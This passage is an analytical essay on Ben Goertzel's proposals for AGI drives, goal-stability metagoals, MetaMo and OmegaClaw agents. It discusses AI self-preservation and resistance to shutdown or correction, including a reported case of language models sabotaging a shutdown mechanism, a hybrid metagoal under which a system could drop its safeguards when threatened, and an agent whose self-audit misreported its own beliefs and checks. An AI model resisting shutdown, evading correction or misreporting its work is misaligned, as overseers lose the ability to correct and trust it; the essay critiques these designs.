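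But these are the joy, growth and choice of the system that has the drives. The 2004 essay's section on creating "Volition-Respecting AI" concerns other people's choices, and an AI can make many choices of its own without respecting theirs. The link supports kindness only if G1 is already in place.

### Self-preservation and the off switch

Bostrom's other well-known thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that a broad range of agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the obvious example, since a machine cannot make paperclips once it is switched off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made much the same argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives".

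In 2015 Goertzel saw "more than a small hint of anthropomorphism and biomorphism" in this. He compared it to a dog assuming that future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields. He also imagined two competing AGIs. System A can create any successor it can think of, while system B can create only successors that continue its own identity. He expected systems like A to win because they have more designs to choose from. He thought a system that insisted on keeping its utility function would have the same disadvantage as B.

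Six years later he made self-maintenance half of G0, so a mind with G0 is in B's position. He partly acknowledges the drawback in *Open-Ended Motivations*, where he writes that a commitment to unbroken continuity may slow self-transformation, and that a system that wants radical change may have to give up continuity. G0 is also less strict than B's rule if it only requires the new self to encompass the old one. But a rival that cared only about self-transcendence would still have more options. So by his earlier argument, minds with G0 should lose to minds that don't care whether they survive.

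Goertzel could avoid this problem by giving up the argument from competition, and in 2015 he said he thought a simple contest between powerful AGIs was unlikely. But giving up the argument would also weaken his later claim that open-ended systems will beat closed-ended ones.

G0 also differs from Omohundro's position in making self-preservation an end in itself. For Omohundro it is a means to other goals, so a paperclip maximiser would melt itself down to make the last few paperclips. Goertzel first denied that advanced minds would acquire a self-preservation drive by default, and then proposed giving them one.

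In a later reply to Omohundro, *Robust Cognitive Strategies for Resource-Rich Minds* (2023), Goertzel argues that Omohundro projects the habits of animals competing for scarce resources onto minds that will have plenty. He compares this to people who can't believe that the Japanese leave their bicycles unlocked in the street. But he also notes that a machine able to print any everyday object would bring abundance by ordinary standards, though not for mathematicians who want ever more powerful computers. A mind that always wants to outgrow itself is more like those mathematicians, so it might still find resources scarce.

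G0 gives such a mind two reasons to resist people shutting it down permanently, since that would end both its individuation and its self-transcendence. Whether it would resist correction is less clear. A mind that expects to become something it cannot now understand has no reason to object to change as such, but it has a reason to object to changes that leave it narrower, and making a dangerous AI safe may require such changes. G1 could give it a reason to accept shutdown if that would protect many others.

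The 2023 essay has a more hopeful idea, that a mind with plenty of memory could store its earlier versions, wake them now and then, explain what it has become and ask whether they approve. If they did not, it could roll back the changes. A mind used to this might see a stored copy as part of itself and have little fear of being paused. But in Goertzel's scheme the mind consults only versions of itself, it may ignore their advice, and nobody outside it controls the rollback.

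Current systems give some evidence on self-preservation. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told to leave it alone. This seems to fit Omohundro's prediction better than Goertzel's 2015 reply, because staying on was useful for the task. The evidence is not decisive, since the models learned from human writing and may have picked up a human attitude to being stopped.

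Goertzel's own team has had the reverse problem. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code, occasionally disables itself by mistake. The team now has it test changes on a clone first to make sure they won't disable it. That is a reasonable precaution, and also a small example of instrumental convergence, because the engineers had to make the agent better at surviving to make it a useful assistant.

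Shapira asked whether a drive for self-transcendence makes AI safer. Goertzel found the question odd, because he thinks all complex self-organising systems have this drive and that attempts to suppress it will fail. But he answered "on the whole, sure", since the alternative is to permanently fix the values of some part of 2026 society in a very powerful system. This is a good argument against permanent values, but it doesn't favour G0 over an AI that people can correct, because people could update that AI's values as they learned more.

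### What people might owe such a mind

Some people in the movement for beneficial general intelligence think humans would owe AIs the freedom to follow both drives. The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023) announced a summit for this movement that Goertzel's organisations, SingularityNET and TrueAGI, organised in Panama City in early 2024. According to a statement in P2P Foundation's *Beneficial General Intelligence*, new intelligent entities should never be "considered just instrumentally", but should be humanity's companions and allies, "free to pursue their trajectories of individuation and self-transcendence".

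The P2P Foundation credits the statement to Marta Lenartowicz (spelled "Lenartowitz" there) and colleagues. It lists a draft constitution for beneficial general intelligence separately, so the statement should not be read as part of that draft. Lenartowicz also appeared with Weinbaum on a panel about the foundations of morality at a beneficial AGI event that Mindplex covered. *Participatory framework creating global AGI constitution*, which Goertzel co-wrote in 2024, is more cautious, calling for ethical foundations for our dealings with artificial sentient life that "may emerge".

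Weinbaum had already given Goertzel a moral reason for such freedom in 2015. He said that people can force intelligent agents to follow rigid goals, but that slave societies did much the same to human beings and "there is no happy end to such stories". The comparison is strong if the agents can suffer or have interests of their own. Individuation and self-transcendence do not show that they can or do, because a system could maintain itself and change radically without feeling anything.

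If an AI has interests, its freedom would presumably be limited where it threatens others, as human freedom is. Switching off a sentient AI is a hard case, because designers who give it a drive to go on existing also give it a stronger claim against being switched off. They may then have to choose between wronging the AI and endangering people. They could avoid some of this conflict by leaving out the drive.

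## Building the balance into a system that rewrites itself

An AGI that keeps rewriting itself may outgrow the values its designers gave it. To address this problem, Goertzel (2014) described GOLEM, a structure that engineers could wrap around many kinds of AGI. He argued informally that a GOLEM system might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

A decade later, Goertzel took a more mathematical approach in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). A metagoal is a goal about how a system's other goals may change. One kind aims for goal stability, keeping the top-level goals nearly the same while the system modifies itself. The other aims for moderated goal evolution, letting those goals change by only a limited amount at each step.

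Goertzel prefers metagoals to more common proposals, such as making part of the code unchangeable, adding guardrails, or having one AI guard another. He expects the adaptable parts of a mind to find ways around the fixed parts. The mind could also ask or bribe people to change the fixed parts, or negotiate with them. AI guards would need good motives themselves. He doesn't think metagoals can guarantee anything either, but he hopes they will strongly bias how a system develops.

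### The goal-stability rule

Write G(t) for the system's goals at time t, and d for a measure of how different two sets of goals are. The system spends most of its time on its ordinary goals and some of it on keeping to this rule, where N is a fixed interval:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

Each change in the goals must be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed factor, c. Goertzel gives no numbers, but suppose c is 0.8 and the first change is 10 units. The next change must be under 8 units, the one after that under 6.4, and so on. All the later changes together total less than 40 units, so the goals stay less than 50 units from where they started.

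The real world is noisier. If outside events add 1 unit to every change, the changes settle near 5 units each instead of shrinking to nothing, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. Goertzel expects something like this and calls it a low-amplitude "tremor". He also thinks the metagoal will prevent unbounded drift, but that doesn't follow from keeping each change small. A hundred 5-unit changes would move the goals 500 units if they all went in the same direction, and typically about 50 units if their directions were random. Both distances keep growing with more changes.

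Goertzel compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. His rule supplies the friction but not the spring that pulls an oscillator back to one place.

### Where the proof sketch falls short

Goertzel describes his treatment as semi-formal, and he sketches his proofs without completing them. The main one relies on a contraction, an operation that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. "Halve the number and add 3" is a contraction. Repeating it from 10 gives 8, 7, 6.5 and so on, and repeating it from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on. The gap between the two series halves each time, and both approach 6, the operation's fixed point, which it leaves unchanged. According to the Contraction Mapping Theorem, a contraction on a space without gaps has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the operation from any starting point leads toward it.

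In Goertzel's version, each point is a set of probabilities, one for each state the system might be in, including its goals and memories. An operation F turns the probabilities for one long interval into those for the next. He argues that the metagoal keeps making changes to the goals smaller, so F should be a contraction on average. The system should then settle into a single stable pattern.

This argument has a gap because the rule compares successive goals of one system, while a contraction compares two systems. Suppose goals lie along a line, with one system starting at 0 and another at 100. Both change by 10 units, then 7, then 4.9 and so on, in the same direction. Both obey the rule with c = 0.8, and they settle at about 33 and 133, still 100 units apart. A contraction would make each system's changes shrink, but it would also bring the two systems closer together, so obeying the rule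 doesn't guarantee a contraction.

This is fortunate, because if every starting point led to the same end state, the initial goals would make no difference in the long run, and a machine built to protect people would end up with the same goals as one built to make paperclips. The rule does better without the theorem, because each system stops fairly near its starting point when there is no noise.

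A fixed point of F is also hard to reconcile with self-transcendence. F covers the system's memory and thinking as well as its goals, so once the probabilities stop changing, the system can fluctuate but can't keep becoming more capable. Goertzel writes that its cognitive content may still evolve "radically and unpredictably". That evolution could include lasting growth only if the fixed point applied to the goals alone, or to how fast they change.

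Goertzel lists seven ways in which the argument could fail in practice:

- The system puts too little effort into the metagoal.
- Noise increases the changes faster than the metagoal reduces them.
- Rare but extreme events cause large jumps.
- The measure d leaves out something important, so the system looks stable while it drifts in other respects.
- The system's behaviour is too irregular, with sudden jumps where the argument assumes smooth change.
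- The system has several stable sets of goals, or it cycles between them or behaves chaotically.
- Later self-modifications work around the metagoal.

Several stable sets of goals are a problem for the theorem, but a designer who wants different starting goals to stay different needs them.

A poor measure is especially hard to notice because the system does the measuring itself. *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes a case involving Max Botnick, the first agent Goertzel's team built on OmegaClaw. When asked to audit its beliefs about itself, the agent recorded seven. Five turned out to be inflated, but the audit caught none of them. A challenge from one of Goertzel's colleagues exposed the problem. The agent attributed its failure to having conflicting information in separate compartments that it never compared.

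Goertzel then added θ, the share of hidden errors that audits expose, to a mathematical model of honesty. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty helps, because the system can't respond to errors it can't detect. A single incident, known partly from the agent's own account, is weak evidence. But a system that judges how far it has drifted from its former goals could easily miss errors in the same way.

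### Limiting the pace of change

Goertzel first adapts the contraction argument to moderated goal evolution. The system estimates how much its goals could plausibly have varied over an interval and brings this figure steadily closer to a target. This takes more work than comparing old goals with new ones, because the system has to consider histories that didn't happen.

His other version has a simpler limit:

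d(G(t+N), G(t)) < k

This limits how fast the goals can change but not how far they can move in total. If k is 1, a hundred steps can move the goals up to 100 units, and a system could give up every value it started with while obeying the rule at each step.

Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem. Under this theorem, a continuous operation that maps a space into itself leaves at least one point unchanged if the space is compact (roughly, limited in extent) and convex (the average of any two permitted states is also permitted). Goertzel writes these conditions into the metagoal. He expects hardware limits to keep the space compact for long periods, though he grants that compactness may seem to conflict with open-ended intelligence.

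The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the system will reach it. For example, if you keep rotating a disc by a quarter turn, its centre stays put and every other point circles forever. Goertzel's argument therefore depends on another part of the metagoal, which has the system search through possible changes to itself, perhaps by simulating them, and reject those that would make it unstable. He thinks this suits minds with far more computing power than people or early AGIs will have.

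Such a search works only if the system can predict its own successors, so Goertzel argues that this metagoal gives the system a motive to remain comprehensible to itself. But self-transcendence means becoming something that earlier versions could not have understood. A system could remain predictable and still transcend itself if it could predict what its successor will value without understanding how the successor will think, but Goertzel doesn't show that this is possible.

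In more flexible versions of both rules, the system may also revise the metagoal and the measure d. There is a practical reason to allow this. *HyperAgents* (2026), a paper from Meta, observes that self-improving systems typically rely on fixed, handcrafted mechanisms to guide their improvement, which limits how fast they can improve.

A changing measure weakens the limit k, however. If the measure became 10% less sensitive at every step, then after 50 steps it would record a change of nearly 200 original units as 1. Goertzel also limits how much the measure may change at each step, which slows this loss of sensitivity but doesn't prevent it. The stability rule is more robust because it compares two changes using the same measure, so a uniform loss of sensitivity cancels out.

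### The hybrid metagoal

Goertzel doesn't expect an AGI to follow either rule all the time. He suggests a hybrid metagoal, which in his example works as follows:

1. While the system is satisfying its ordinary goals tolerably well, it prefers moderated evolution and may revise its metagoal and measure. If it can't do this reliably, it falls back on the simpler options, such as goal stability.
2. If it keeps failing badly at its goals, it leans towards changing them, even when the mathematical conditions for doing so safely don't fully hold.
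3. If survival or growth seems infeasible under both rules, it may set them aside and begin "more adventurous self-modification".

In the third case, neither rule protects the original goals any longer, and the system itself decides when the case applies. A mind with a strong drive to grow could see almost any limit on its goals as an obstacle to growth. If people tried to shut it down because it had become dangerous, its survival would seem infeasible under its present rules, so it could drop them when people most needed them.

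The only protection left would be whatever good values the system still had and any controls outside it. Goertzel doubts that such controls will work on AGIs at or above human level. A designer could leave out the third case. The system might then sometimes shut down or stop growing when a more adventurous one would have carried on, but many people would accept that.

### Goals that grow back

In 2026 Goertzel revised the framework to add the missing mechanism for restoring a goal. *Goals That Grow Back* distinguishes three ways a system can have a goal. A system stores a goal if it contains a sentence expressing it. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't move it away from the goal. The system possesses the goal if it would rebuild the goal after someone deleted the sentence. An honest person's honesty is spread through her habits, memories and relationships,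 so there is no such sentence to delete.

Goertzel pictures a dial that shows how far the system is from securely possessing its goal. Damage and self-modification raise the reading, and repair lowers it. With the earlier numbers, if each change adds 1 unit and repair removes a fifth of the distance before the next one, the dial settles at 5. This time the 5 units are the total distance from the intended goal rather than the size of each further change, so the drift stays limited however many changes follow.

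The system needs a "gate", which vets deliberate changes, and a "weave" of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. A gate alone doesn't protect against forgetting or corruption, and even a perfect weave may not survive one approved change that is too large. So the gate should compare each proposed change with the system's current capacity for repair. Larger changes are acceptable if the system has longer to recover between them, so the balance between keeping one's values and outgrowing oneself depends partly on how changes are scheduled. Repair also competes with other processes for computing resources. An attacker could therefore erode a goal without changing it directly, by taking resources away from repair, so Goertzel wants to guarantee repair a minimum share.

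A reader commenting on the post objects that the dial can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. If people corrected a bad goal, a system that possessed it deeply might treat the correction as damage and restore the goal. The objection seems right. People could try to change the supporting memories and repair rules as well, but they would have to find them all, and a better weave would make that harder.

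### MetaMo and its contraction condition

MetaMo applies similar mathematics to an agent's motivation from moment to moment. Lian and Goertzel described it in the proceedings of the AGI 2025 conference, and Anna Mikeda and Goertzel summarise it in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. MetaMo treats an agent's goals and modulators (settings that affect how the agent thinks, such as its level of arousal) as a single state. At each update, the agent appraises what the situation means for its motivation, then decides what to do.

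Two overgoals, individuation and transcendence, stand above the ordinary goals and shape how the agent pursues them. Individuation strengthens cautious settings and transcendence strengthens exploratory ones. The whole update, again called F, has to meet this condition for any two states x and y:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Unlike the 2024 rule, this compares two states, and the added ε allows for some irregularity. It is meant to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour. If c is 0.8 and ε is 1, repeated updates bring any two states to within about 5 units of each other. This also applies to one agent's state at two different times, so as long as F stays the same, the agent's motivation ends up in a small region and stays there.

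That leaves little room for transcendence in the agent's motives. The agent can still gain knowledge and skills, which aren't part of this state. Its motives can also move to a new region if F changes, because the agent either faces new situations or rewrites how it appraises and decides. But the condition doesn't limit how far a series of such changes can move them, so it permits radical growth only where it no longer protects the original goals.

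### Two conversational agents

In June 2026, Mikeda and Goertzel adapted MetaMo for agents that mainly talk. They combined it with OpenPsi, an older model of needs and modulators from the OpenCog project. The needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, care for the user and staying within legitimate bounds. The agent tries to keep each need within a target band, much as a body regulates its temperature, instead of maximising it. An agent that maximised care, for example, might never leave a user alone.

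The agent estimates its needs and sets its modulators before it interprets what the user said, so it may interpret the same remark differently in different states. It then scores possible actions, such as empathising, asking a question or staying silent. After acting, it compares the effect on its needs with what it expected and learns from the difference.

Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections, especially about safety or legitimacy, to work almost like vetoes. Their formula doesn't ensure this, because it applies each objection only to the goal it concerns and then adds up the goals. Suppose competence and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action that scores 0.9 on competence but meets a total objection on legitimacy gets 0.45 overall, because the objection only reduces the legitimacy term to zero. It therefore beats an action that scores 0.4 on both, which gets 0.40. Using the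 safety and legitimacy objections to scale down the whole sum would fix this.

A last formula, the governor, controls how quickly the agent's motivational state changes:

new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · target state

Individuation lowers α and transcendence raises it, so the overgoals affect how fast the agent changes more directly than the direction of that change. Even with α at 0.2, an agent that keeps the same target covers about 89% of the distance to it in ten updates.

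One of the two example agents, CompanionAgent, guides people through reflection and meditation. When a student arrives in distress, the agent's needs for care and competence rise, it registers concern, and it chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. The other, ResearchAgent, searches literature and runs proof-checking tools. When asked for a summary of research on sleep and memory, it first asks the user to narrow the question, because this reduces uncertainty with less effort than a long search. Both examples are walk-throughs of the design rather than records of user tests.

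Self-transcendence has become much more modest here. For CompanionAgent, it means prioritizing depth and meaning in its guidance, and for ResearchAgent, it means searching more widely and drawing more analogies.

### What engineers have built and measured

Mikeda and Goertzel write that their design isn't a complete implemented system, and that they have not finished connecting its scoring rule to MetaMo's contraction condition. Some parts exist as code. A project notice, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, points to a public repository with code and user documentation, but gives no results. In *OpenCog Hyperon: OpenPSI*, the developer Yosef Zewdu reports a working port of OpenPsi's model of needs to MeTTa, the programming language of Hyperon (the rebuilt OpenCog). SingularityNET announced MetaMo on 19 August 2025, according to MEXC's *SingularityNET Launches MetaMo, an AGI Motivation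 System Framework* (2025). The announcement illustrated the framework with an online research assistant, which Coinlive describes as a conceptual application.

OmegaClaw agents already run, and they modify themselves. But when Goertzel asked the agent Max Botnick about checks for contradictions between its compartments, it said it had built and validated the checks but was not yet running them in its continuous loop.

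Goertzel also proposes measuring how firmly an agent possesses a goal. Researchers would copy the agent into a sandbox, delete the goal's explicit statement or some of the memories that support it, and record how quickly the goal returns. They could then check whether the results predict recovery from other kinds of damage. He says the team can do this with current systems, but he had no measurements when he wrote the post at the opening of the AGI-26 conference.

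Just after that conference, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposed a loop in which groups of OmegaClaw agents add one new mechanism at a time to their own design, test it, and keep or reject it. The tests would check for broken permissions and failed rollbacks as well as gains in ability, but the team has not built the tests yet. In the planned test of self-modification, a fixed policy program decides what the agents may do, and no learned component can grant itself new permissions. Goertzel expects this kind of guardrail to fail once AGI reaches human level.
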